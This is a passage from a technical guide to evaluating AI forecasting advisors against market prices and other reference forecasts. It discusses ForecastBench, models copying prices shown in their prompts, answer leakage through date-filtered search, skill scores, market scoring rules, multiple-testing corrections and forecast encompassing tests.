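Even a strong reference can mislead if it comes from the wrong day. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a good example because its organisers publish both their data and their scoring code. It aims to test AI forecasters only on questions that nobody can yet answer. The organisers release a new set every two weeks, now with 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from regularly updated data such as conflict counts, economic statistics and share prices. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

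The organisers build each question set ten days before the forecasts are due, which gives them time to survey people when they want a human comparison. In the original design, AI teams received the questions 24 hours before the deadline. Each market question comes with a "freeze value", the market price on the day the organisers built the set. Models receive this value on the Tournament leaderboard, which allows any tools, but not on the Baseline leaderboard, which tests models without tools.

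Karger and colleagues' original rules also show how easily a test of accuracy can end up rewarding agreement. Until a market question resolved, they scored each forecast by its squared distance from the market's latest price, because prices tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. But an advisor that had correctly spotted something traders were missing would have scored badly until the traders caught up or the question resolved.

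Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how the ten-day delay affects the price's accuracy. The Tournament leaderboard adjusts scores on market questions for difficulty, using the price on the day the forecasts were due. On 3,175 resolved questions, this later price had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the freeze value, so ten more days of news and trading improved the score by 0.0076. For comparison, the superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.0173 on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved.

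The delay can make an advisor look worse or better than it is. An advisor that copies the price from its prompt will do about 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, even though it exactly repeated the consensus it saw. If an advisor instead looks up the live price just before the deadline and submits that, it will beat the freeze value by the same amount. An evaluator who used the freeze value as the reference would credit this advisor with a contribution, though it had only read a newer consensus. The fair reference for measuring what an advisor found out is the price when it stopped gathering information.

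### Showing the advisor the reference

If the advisor sees the reference, the evaluation tests whether it can improve on an existing forecast, which many users will want it to do. Otherwise, the evaluation tests what the advisor can work out alone. The two tests can rank models differently, mainly because a model that can see a good forecast can copy it.

On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 mostly restated the market prices in its prompts. In 2025 it was the best AI model on the Tournament leaderboard's market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying also obscured the progress of AI forecasting. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when they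 saw the price and by 0.036 a year when they didn't.

The organisers run their own baseline models with and without the market price on identical questions, which allows a cleaner comparison. Dominus analysed 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. The results use the Brier Index, a rescaled score on which higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and the price helped in 29 of the 30 runs. The models were barely better than a constant 50% without the price, and even when given it they scored lower than they would have by copying it. A reader who saw only the 68.1 might credit the models with accuracy that came almost entirely from the traders.

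These models couldn't look up recent news. Alur and colleagues tested whether search changes the result by running their forecaster on the 76 market questions with and without search, and with and without the market price. They also blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets so that the forecaster couldn't find the prices through search. The table gives the Brier scores. The market price alone scored 0.096.

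| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

When the forecaster saw the price but could not search, its forecasts were worse than the price. With search, its forecasts beat the price whether or not it saw the price. Search improved the score by 0.031 when Alur and colleagues hid the price and by 0.028 when they showed it, so nearly all of its benefit remained. They conclude that access to the price greatly reduces the effect of search, because the price already summarises much of the news, but these figures give that conclusion little support. Showing the price improved the searching forecaster's score by 0.010. Search and the price each seem to have supplied something the other lacked, although 76 questions are too few to be confident about differences this small.

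The wording of the request can matter as much as whether the advisor sees the reference. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* showed models the analysts' average earnings forecast in both versions of its task. The direct version asked for a forecast. The anchored version asked the models to adjust the analysts' average, but to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the company's filing gave strong evidence for a change. Anchoring moved the models' forecasts closer to the analysts' but further from actual earnings.

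With anchoring, the models beat the best individual analyst 7.4 percentage points less often and beat the median analyst about as often as before. The average error rose by 10.8, which is odd because the prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction. A few companies with extreme earnings per share could account for most of the increase, so the comparison with individual analysts is more reliable evidence. An evaluator who recorded only that the model "saw the consensus" would have missed the difference between the two versions.

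### When the reference or the answer leaks

Hiding a reference works only if the advisor can't find it elsewhere. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that models may find human forecasts in their training data or search results. For example, people had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning there. A model that repeated their estimate would seem to have reached it independently. Blocking market websites removes the most direct source, but news articles also quote market odds.

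Metaculus kept its reference private in the 2025 tournament. Ten professional forecasters answered a sample of the bots' questions on pages the bots couldn't see, so a bot that agreed with them hadn't copied them. Bots had two hours to answer each question and the professionals had two days, so the two groups may have worked from slightly different news.

Leaked outcomes do more damage than leaked forecasts. To avoid waiting for results, researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved and limit the search engine to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on about 390 questions. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one returned page revealed the answer.

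Many of the pages were old but contained newer content. A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article's list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages displayed the wrong date, so rechecking dates wouldn't have caught them. Omissions could also be informative. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war implied that there hadn't been one.

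El Lahib and colleagues then gave the model gpt-oss-120b different selections of pages for 93 questions whose answers had appeared in Google's search results. With pages that didn't leak the answer, it scored 0.242 (lower is better), about the same as with no pages. With pages that stated the answer or strongly hinted at it, it scored 0.108. The same model had judged which pages leaked, so the two steps may share some mistakes, but the effect is too large for those mistakes to account for it. An evaluator who trusted the date filter could easily have concluded that the model, though useless on its own, forecast well with search.

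Better filtering helps a great deal. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. *OracleProto* (2026) reports 137 leaks in 10,000 filtered results, or 1.37%. But these rates are per result, and an advisor may read dozens of results for each question. If it read 50, and leaks occurred independently at the lower rate, about half of the questions would have at least one leak. The share of questions affected is probably lower, because leaks are likely to cluster on certain questions and a leaked fact doesn't always reveal the answer. Evaluators should therefore report the share of questions affected as well as the share of results containing leaks.

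A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told the model its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody adds newer facts to its standing instructions.

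On the 208 questions in Douven's main set, the average of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than the average of ten larger ones. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap was 8.9%. Much of the larger models' apparent advantage seems to have come from answers already in their training data.

Asking about future events prevents outcomes from leaking to the advisor, but it means waiting for those outcomes. An advisor with internet access can still find the market price, and Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to do so without being told to.

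### Keeping the record

Much of this is easy to control before the advice arrives and very hard to reconstruct later. An evaluator can follow four steps.

1. **Fix the reference for each question before seeing any advice.** Include a rule for what to use if the market has too little trading. Choosing afterwards makes it possible to pick whichever reference flatters the advisor.
2. **Save the reference with its date and time.** Ideally, save it once when the advisor stops gathering information and again just before the advice reaches anyone, since traders who read the advice may move the price.
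3. **Record the overseer's prior as a probability before the advice arrives.** Note whether the overseer had already seen the market price or another forecast.
4. **Log what the advisor could see.** This includes the full prompt, the search queries, copies of the pages as they looked at the time, any blocked websites, and the model's version and release date.

Suppose an overseer writes down 35% at 8:00. The advisor finishes its research at 9:00, when the market price is 40%, and its report arrives at 15:00 with a forecast of 60%. By then, a company has made an announcement and the price has risen to 58%. The advisor was 20 points above the market when it finished its research, so it may have found something that traders had missed. But when the overseer reads the report, she could get nearly the same number from the market. If the evaluator had saved only the 15:00 price, the advisor would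 seem to have repeated the consensus. If the advisor's logged research includes a draft of the announcement, the evaluator also knows where the 20 points came from.

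## Skill scores against a reference forecast

Once the reference is on record, an evaluator can score it on the same questions as the advice and compare the two. The islands example used the Brier version of the skill score. The general version works with any scoring rule:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{S_{\text{advice}} - S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The bottom of the fraction is the distance from the reference to a perfect score, and the top is how much of that distance the advice covers. A perfect Brier score is 0, so for the Brier score the formula reduces to

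$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the advice}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}.$$

In the four-advisor example, the consensus scores 0.21. Advisor A copies it and gets a skill score of 0. B gets 1 − 0.17/0.21, or 0.19. C gets −0.24 and D gets −0.76.

B's probabilities are exactly right, so its 0.19 is the best skill score possible for an advisor that knows only which group each question belongs to. A score of 1 would require knowing every outcome in advance, and half of these questions are toss-ups.

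C may know something despite its negative skill score. The reference forecast here is the overall frequency of the event, so its score is the uncertainty term in Bröcker's decomposition, and the skill score becomes resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. For C that is (0.04 − 0.09)/0.21. An advisor who answered 48% to every question would have almost the same skill score as C, with no resolution and a reliability term of about 0.05.

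A positive score is better evidence. If the reference is calibrated, someone who has both forecasts can always switch from the reference to the advice, so the advisor contributes at least as much as switching improves the score. Switching to B improves the score by 0.04, which is also B's full contribution. Switching to C makes the score 0.05 worse, which is consistent with a contribution of 0.04 or of nothing. If the reference is badly calibrated, even a positive score may reflect only a correction the user could have made without the advisor.

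### Ratios and differences

Dividing by the reference's score makes the result easy to read but can make average skill misleading in small samples. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, the reference forecast is always 90%, and an advisor's forecast is always 80%. Their long-run Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.10, so the advisor's skill score is −0.11. If an evaluator calculates skill in batches of ten questions, the event happens all ten times in 35% of batches. In those batches, the reference scores 0.01 and the advisor scores 0.04, giving a skill score of −3. The average skill score over all possible batches is about −1.07, nearly ten times as bad as the long-run figure. The reference's Brier score minus the advisor's averages −0.01 for any batch size.

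The ratio can also reward misreporting. Suppose an evaluator calculates a skill score for each question and averages them. On one question, the reference says *r* and the forecaster believes *q*. The report with the best expected skill score is

$$p = \frac{q r^2}{q r^2 + (1-q)(1-r)^2}.$$

If the consensus is 70% and the forecaster believes 50%, the forecaster maximizes their expected skill score by reporting 84%, even though they think the consensus is already too high. This happens because the reference's error is small when the outcome it favors occurs, and dividing by a small number magnifies the forecaster's error in those cases. The distortion shrinks if the evaluator sums the forecaster's scores and the reference's scores over many questions before dividing, since no single outcome then changes the denominator much.

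Subtracting the reference's score avoids both problems. The forecaster can't influence that score, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) uses differences for this reason and cites Wheatcroft (2019), who showed that the ratio is biased and fragile in small samples and recommended differences instead. On this scale A scores 0, B scores 0.04, C scores −0.05 and D scores −0.16.

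The drawback of reporting only the difference in scores is that 0.02 is a modest gain over a reference that scores 0.21 but a very large one over a reference that scores 0.04. An evaluator can deal with this by publishing the difference, its margin of error and the reference's score, so that readers can calculate the relative gain.

### Paying for the difference

A difference of scores can also serve as a payment. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a market scoring rule, under which a market always displays a current probability and anyone may replace it with their own. When the outcome arrives, each participant receives the score of their report minus the score of the report they replaced. With the logarithmic rule, the payment is

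$$b \ln\frac{\text{new probability of what happened}}{\text{old probability of what happened}},$$

where *b* sets the stakes. Raising the probability of what turns out to happen earns money, lowering it loses money, and leaving the price alone pays nothing.

Suppose each of the 100 questions in the example has a market at 70%, with *b* equal to 1. Advisor B moves the first 50 prices to 90%, which gains 0.25 if the event happens and loses 1.10 if it doesn't. B moves the other prices to 50%, which loses 0.34 if the event happens and gains 0.51 if it doesn't. B's average profit is 0.10 per question, the same as B's contribution in nats. A never moves a price and earns nothing. C loses 0.12 per question because the rule scores only the number C reports, not what someone else could have worked out from it.

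The sponsor of such a market doesn't pay more when more people use it. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that each participant in effect pays off the one before, so the intermediate scores cancel and the sponsor owes only the last report's score minus the first's. If the opening price is the sponsor's honest belief, the sponsor's expected cost is at most *b* times the entropy of that belief, or 0.61*b* for an opening price of 70%. The rule also works when only one participant knows anything, whereas an ordinary market can fail because nobody wants to trade against the one informed person.

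The payment depends on the order in which advisors report. If two advisors have identical information, the first to move the price collects the whole profit and the second gets nothing. Each payment correctly measures what the advisor added to the price they faced, but it is a poor guide to which advisor knows more.

Metaculus compares forecasters with one another instead of with a price. Its *Scores FAQ* defines a forecaster's Peer score on a question as 100 times the average difference between their log score and everyone else's. Higher scores are better, and the scores on a question always add up to zero. For example, if three people give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that happens, their Peer scores are 37.9, −5.3 and −32.6.

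A Peer score of zero means matching the average forecaster's score, and the crowd's combined forecast usually does better than that. The Peer score equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the geometric mean of the others' probabilities, all for the outcome that occurred. Because an ordinary average is never below the geometric mean of the same numbers, an advisor that always submitted the average of everyone else's forecasts would never get a negative Peer score. It would get a positive one whenever the others disagreed, even if it knew nothing about the questions. Metaculus acknowledges that copying its published crowd forecast would earn decent scores, and it hides that forecast at the start of many tournament questions to prevent copying.

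### Why subtracting the reference leaves the ranking alone

A benchmark designer who worries about copying might want to add a column showing each model's edge over the market. If every model answers the same questions, this column will put them in the same order as before. Write $S_{fi}$ for forecaster *f*'s score on question *i* and $R_i$ for the reference's score. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - S_{fi}) = \bar R - \bar S_f,$$

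$$(\bar R - \bar S_f) - (\bar R - \bar S_g) = \bar S_g - \bar S_f.$$

The reference cancels when comparing any two forecasters *f* and *g*. The Brier skill score calculated from totals also ranks forecasters in the same order, because it divides every forecaster's score by the same number.

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The July 2024 round scored 130 combinations of model and prompt on market questions. The market price had a Brier score of 0.069, and the best entry scored 0.100. Fourteen of the top fifteen entries had the price in their prompts. Ranking all the entries by edge over the market would have produced the same top fifteen in the same order.

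The subtraction adds a zero point. All 130 entries had a negative edge, so a user with access to the price would have done better to use it alone than to adopt any of their forecasts. The leaderboard ranking doesn't show this, even for the entry in first place.

The reference affects the ranking when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose one advisor scores 0.06 on easy questions where the market scores 0.05, and another scores 0.17 on hard ones where the market scores 0.20. The first has the better (lower) raw score, but only the second beat the market. Dominus cites simulations in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested how well different scores recover the true ranking when forecasters answer different sets of questions. A Brier score adjusted for each question's difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81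 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score, and 0.64 for the unadjusted Brier score.

### What copying the price earns on ForecastBench

ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard scores forecasts on market questions against the market price, though it doesn't display the zero point. For each question, the organisers subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the squared error of the forecast. The adjusted score is the average of these differences, so zero means that the forecaster was as accurate as the market, and a negative score means that the forecaster was more accurate.

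They then convert it to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100 times one minus the square root of the Brier score. To get a number on this scale, they first add back *C*, the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions:

$$\text{index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{C + \text{adjusted score}}\right).$$

On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.0769. Someone who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. Someone who copied the older price in the prompt would score 0.0076 worse and have an index of 70.93.

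| Forecast | Adjusted score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 72.26 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 70.93 |

Cassi, a system from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Dominus counts 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries at or below 70.93, so about three quarters of the entries would have done at least as well by repeating the number in the prompt.

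On a single question, the index equals 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, which isn't a proper score. The post that introduced the index called it strictly proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader objected. The mistake doesn't affect the rankings, because the organisers average the scores before taking the square root.

The index can also change while the forecasts stay the same, which is a more practical problem. The superforecasters gave their answers once, in July 2024, and their adjusted score has stayed at about −0.0173. But their index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because harder questions entered the pool and raised *C* by 37%.

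Ratios of Brier scores can mislead because they can change while the difference between the scores stays the same. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the index scores of the superforecasters and the best AI on market questions back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, and described the AI's error rate as about 50% larger. If both had kept the same margins relative to the market until August, the same calculation would have given 0.060 and 0.079. The difference would still have been about 0.02, but the AI's error rate would have been only about a third larger.

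### Testing 527 forecasters at once

Some entries must score above zero by luck, so Dominus calculated a 95% interval for each adjusted score by resampling the questions 2,000 times. This covered the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. The whole interval was below zero for 437 entries and above zero for only two, Cassi and the superforecaster median, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus is a pseudonym and *The Copier Line* is a forum post, but others can repeat the analysis because it uses the organisers' public data and scoring code.

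If an entry is exactly as good as the market, its interval will fall entirely on the winning side 2.5% of the time. Setting aside the 437 clear losers leaves 90 entries. If none of those had a real edge, we would still expect about two to appear to beat the market, which matches the number that did.

To allow for this, Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false findings to 5% of all findings. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* where the *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/527, and counts every result up to that position as significant. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

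The correction raised the number of losers from 437 to 442 because its cutoff grows with the number of findings. With 442 findings, the cutoff is 0.05 × 442/527, or 0.042, which is looser than the original 0.025.

The cutoff for winners is very strict. A single winner would need a *p*-value below 0.05/527, or 0.000095, but 2,000 resamples can't produce one smaller than 0.0005, so even a brilliant forecaster would have failed if it were the only winner. Cassi and the superforecasters miss the cutoff by so much that they wouldn't pass with more resampling either, but the result is better described as a lack of strong evidence for any winner than as evidence that there are none.

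The post's opening also slightly overstates the result when it says that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were handed. The test compares them with the due-date price, which none of them received. Given enough questions, even a forecaster that exactly copied the price in its prompt could be among the 442.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because other people had named both before the analysis. This isn't very convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, largely the same data that Dominus then tested. The correction is meant to solve this problem of picking a top entry and testing it on the results that put it there. The superforecasters have a better case because the institute chose them as its human comparison before anyone knew their scores,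 though their result rests on 57 questions from one round.

### The argument over parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that an AI system and the superforecaster median are equally accurate across market and data questions combined. The *p*-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high *p*-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

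This is compatible with the market comparison, where the 95% interval for Cassi's adjusted score runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055 and the superforecasters' from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The intervals overlap almost completely, so there is little sign that Cassi and the superforecasters differ. Both intervals lie just below zero, so each forecaster may have a small edge over the market price, but neither edge is strong enough to stand out from a search through 527 entries.

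In reply, Good Judgment mainly questioned what the human score represents. The superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams, which have done better in research on forecasting. This objection and the institute's finding can both be true, because an AI that matches the 2024 answers may still do worse than the same people could today under their usual conditions.

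Newer models also share no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison uses each side's score relative to the market price on its own questions. That works only if beating the market by a given amount is about equally hard on both sets of questions.

Good Judgment also complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems were just restating market prices. Dominus found one anonymous entry in the top 30 with 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. But the superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". An advisor that starts from the price and improves it has contributed something, however much of its answer it copied. Its lead over 70.93 measures that contribution, and Cassi's lead is 5.67 points.

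Good Judgment also cited as evidence a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would still have earned a Brier score of 0.0064, where 0 is perfect. One correct forecast of 100% is also weak evidence that such certainty was justified.

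In July, Good Judgment also noted that Metaculus' professional forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but that lead has nearly disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a *p*-value of 0.935. The lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Both sides answered the same questions, so their scores can be compared directly. However, the contest did not test the bots against Good Judgment's own superforecasters, and four of the ten professionals individually outranked every bot.

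The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 answers, but its results don't seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, and for ForecastBench he still linked to the July post.

### How the mix of questions changes skill

An advisor can have positive skill on one set of questions and negative skill on another without its abilities changing. *TimeSeek* shows how large the difference can be. It tested ten models from around the end of 2025 on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, at five points in each market's life. The models could search the web but didn't receive the price. The table gives Brier skill scores against the market price at the time of the forecast.

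| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Intellect-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | 129 | +0.30 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| 10 to 20 points away | 100 | +0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| 20 to 40 points away | 267 | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.63 |
| More than 40 points away | 254 | −0.69 | −1.07 | −1.68 |
| All | 750 | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.53 |

Seven of the ten models beat the market on questions where its forecast was close to 50%, but all ten did much worse than the market where its forecast was close to certain. Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored well ahead of the market on a test with only the first kind of question, and well behind it on a test with only the second.

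Claude's overall skill score is −0.07, whereas the average of its four scores, weighted by the number of forecasts, is −0.24. They differ because the overall score is based on the ratio of Claude's total error to the market's, which gives more weight to questions on which the market makes large errors. For example, if the market's Brier score is 0.24 on toss-ups and 0.03 on near-certainties, Claude's two skill scores combine to +0.19 when the questions are split evenly between the two kinds, and to −0.22 when 90% are near-certainties.

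Skill scores also varied with the market's age and topic. Claude scored +0.17 just after markets opened and −0.83 just before they closed. Early prices may reflect few trades, which leaves a model more room to improve on them, while late prices are often close to certain. Claude beat the market on sports and macroeconomics, but every model did worse than the market on politics and financial markets.

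*TimeSeek* gives no margins of error, and its 129 toss-up forecasts can include the same market several times, so they amount to fewer than 129 independent tests. Its date-limited web search may also have leaked some answers, as happened in El Lahib and colleagues' tests, and a leaked answer helps most when the market's forecast is near 50%. Leaks can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.2 scored +0.125 without search just after markets opened.

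The question mix has little effect on the superforecasters' score. On ForecastBench, about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and forecasters in general do better relative to the market when prices are nearer 50%. The gap between the best and worst price bands averages 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead. But Dominus found that this gap shrinks to 0.013 among entries that are not clearly worse than the market. Using these stronger entries to adjust for the human question mix moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

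As with mixed base rates, the remedy is to publish skill separately for each group, here each price band. If a single figure is necessary, the evaluator should fix the weight of each band before seeing results. The bands must be based on the price at the time of the forecast, because sorting questions by how wrong the market later proved to be would make almost anyone look skilful. For example, an advisor who always answers 50% beats the market on every question where the price was on the wrong side of 50%.

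## Testing whether the advice adds information to the reference

A skill score compares using the advice alone with using the reference alone. Advisor C does worse than the reference on this comparison, with a skill score of −0.24, but someone who corrected its numbers could forecast as well as Advisor B. To detect this kind of contribution, the evaluator checks whether a statistical model containing both the advice and the reference predicts outcomes better than a model containing only the reference.

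The idea comes from economics. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set according to its past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. The less accurate of two forecasts can therefore still be useful. Later economists developed a test of whether one forecast encompasses another, which means that the second adds no predictive information to the first and gets no weight in the best combination of the two.

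*Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006; journal version 2010) extends the test to probabilities. It traces the original test to Chong and Hendry (1986), who wanted to check large economic models that were too unwieldy for conventional tests. *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (Fair and Shiller, 1990) uses a more general form of the test to compare models of economic growth, regressing actual growth rates on the predictions of two models at a time. This procedure requires that forecasts not use future information, and retrospective tests of AI advisors easily break that requirement.

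### How a restricted test can reward an empty advisor

Clements and Harvey compare these two forms with a third, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold studied in 1998. Each form predicts the outcome from the reference *r* and the advice *v*, and the advice adds nothing if its weight *c* is zero.

| Version | Prediction | Restriction on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and Shiller | *a* + *br* + *cv* | None |
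| Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold | *a* + (1 − *c*)*r* + *cv* | They sum to one |
| Chong and Hendry | *a* + *r* + *cv* | The reference keeps a weight of one |

The restrictions matter when the reference is miscalibrated. Suppose a market prices half of all questions at 90% and the other half at 10%, but the events happen 80% and 20% of the time. An advisor answers 50% to every question. If the weights must sum to one, the best combination gives this advisor a weight of 0.25, because three quarters of 90% plus a quarter of 50% is 80%. The Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.16, so the advisor seems to add information. Fair and Shiller's version can move the prices toward 50% without the advisor, using *b* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.125, so the advisor gets no credit for the improvement.

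In simulations, Clements and Harvey found the same pattern with forecasts that used their own information poorly. The unrestricted version correctly gave the second forecast no weight, while the version with weights summing to one gave it a positive weight and Chong and Hendry's gave it a negative one. The restricted versions also have a problem that the unrestricted version avoids when an evaluator trains the forecasting models on limited data. With twice as many test forecasts as training observations, the version with weights summing to one wrongly detected a contribution about 14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

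*Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann, 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which the reference encompasses the advice if no combination of the two beats the unadjusted reference. A miscalibrated reference fails this test even when the advice adds no information. An evaluator who wants to measure what the advice contributes should therefore leave the reference's weight free and test only the weight on the advice.

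Economists usually test only for a positive weight, but a negative weight can also indicate that the advice adds information. Suppose a price rises with both real news and hype, and an advisor measures only the hype. The advisor's numbers may be unrelated to the outcome, but comparing them with the price shows how much of the price to discount. Clements and Harvey report a related case, in which one forecast improved on another only because the two were correlated. Its inputs had no effect of their own on the outcome and no connection with the factor the other forecast had missed.

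### The test for probabilities

For yes/no questions, most recent work fits the model in log-odds, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{r}{1-r} + c\,\log\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

This is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the reference and the advice. The intercept *a* corrects a reference whose probabilities are too high or too low overall, and *b* corrects one whose probabilities are too extreme or too close to 50%. The procedure has four steps.

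1. Replace forecasts of 0% and 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%.
2. Fit the model with the reference alone, then with the advice added.
3. Test whether *c* differs from zero, allowing for questions whose outcomes are related.
4. Fit both models on half of the questions, compare their log scores on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. If the gain disappears, the first fit probably picked up noise.

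Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, ran a close variant of steps 2 and 3 on forecasts of American recessions between 1990 and 2024. Three months ahead, their model's forecast had a coefficient of 0.630 and the benchmark's had one of 0.003 (*p* = 0.96), so they found no sign that the benchmark added information. For another pair of models twelve months ahead, the benchmark's coefficient was 0.308 (*p* = 0.24). They count this as a failure to add information too, but it is much weaker evidence because the estimate is fairly large, even though it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample had only four recessions, covering 36 of its 420 months.

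### Incremental log-likelihood

The coefficient *c* shows how strongly to react to the advice. To measure how much the advice helps, an evaluator can use the incremental log-likelihood, which is the gain in fit per question when the advice joins a model that already contains the reference:

$$\Delta LL = \frac{1}{N}\left[\log L(r,v) - \log L(r)\right].$$

Here log *L* is the sum of the log probabilities the fitted model assigned to the observed outcomes. If the relationship is linear in log-odds, then with enough data Δ*LL* approaches the conditional mutual information between advice and outcome, which is the contribution in nats.

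In the four-advisor example, the consensus is 70% on every question. A constant can't explain why outcomes vary, so the intercept absorbs it, and the model with the reference alone predicts 70% throughout. Advisors A and D also each give the same probability on every question, so adding them doesn't improve the predictions.

| Advisor | Coefficient on the advice | Fitted forecasts | Δ*LL* (nats) |
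|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not estimable | 70% and 70% | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 90% and 50% | 0.102 |
| C | 1.23 | 90% and 50% | 0.102 |
| D | Not estimable | 70% and 70% | 0 |

This is the first test on which C does well. The regression multiplies C's log-odds by 1.23 and adds 1.70, which turns 60% into 90% and 20% into 50%. With 100 questions, a gain of 0.102 nats would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. C's published probabilities are still worse than the consensus, so an evaluator should report a proper score alongside Δ*LL*.

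### When the advice closely follows the price

The coefficient is a poor measure of contribution because it depends on how the advisor expresses its information. Suppose an advisor starts reporting the average of its own log-odds and the market price's. No information is lost, since anyone with the price can undo the averaging. Δ*LL* stays the same, but the coefficient doubles because, at a given price, a one-unit change in the advice now reflects a two-unit change in the advisor's own log-odds.

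The coefficient also becomes very uncertain when the advice closely follows the reference, a problem called collinearity. The regression can estimate what the advice adds only from cases where the two differ. If their correlation is 0.994, as it was between GPT-4.5's answers and the prices it was given, the coefficient's standard error is about nine times as large as it would be for unrelated advice with the same spread. If an advisor copies the price exactly, its coefficient can't be estimated, but its Δ*LL* is zero.

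Vaticinus Research tested both measures on ForecastBench data in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. It compared 46 pairs of forecasts, each pair from the same model and prompt, with and without the market price. Δ*LL* was close to zero in both conditions, at 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it. The coefficient on the forecast fell by a median of 0.19 across 17 base models when they were given the price, but this is not good evidence that copying displaced the models' own information, because they had little even without the price.

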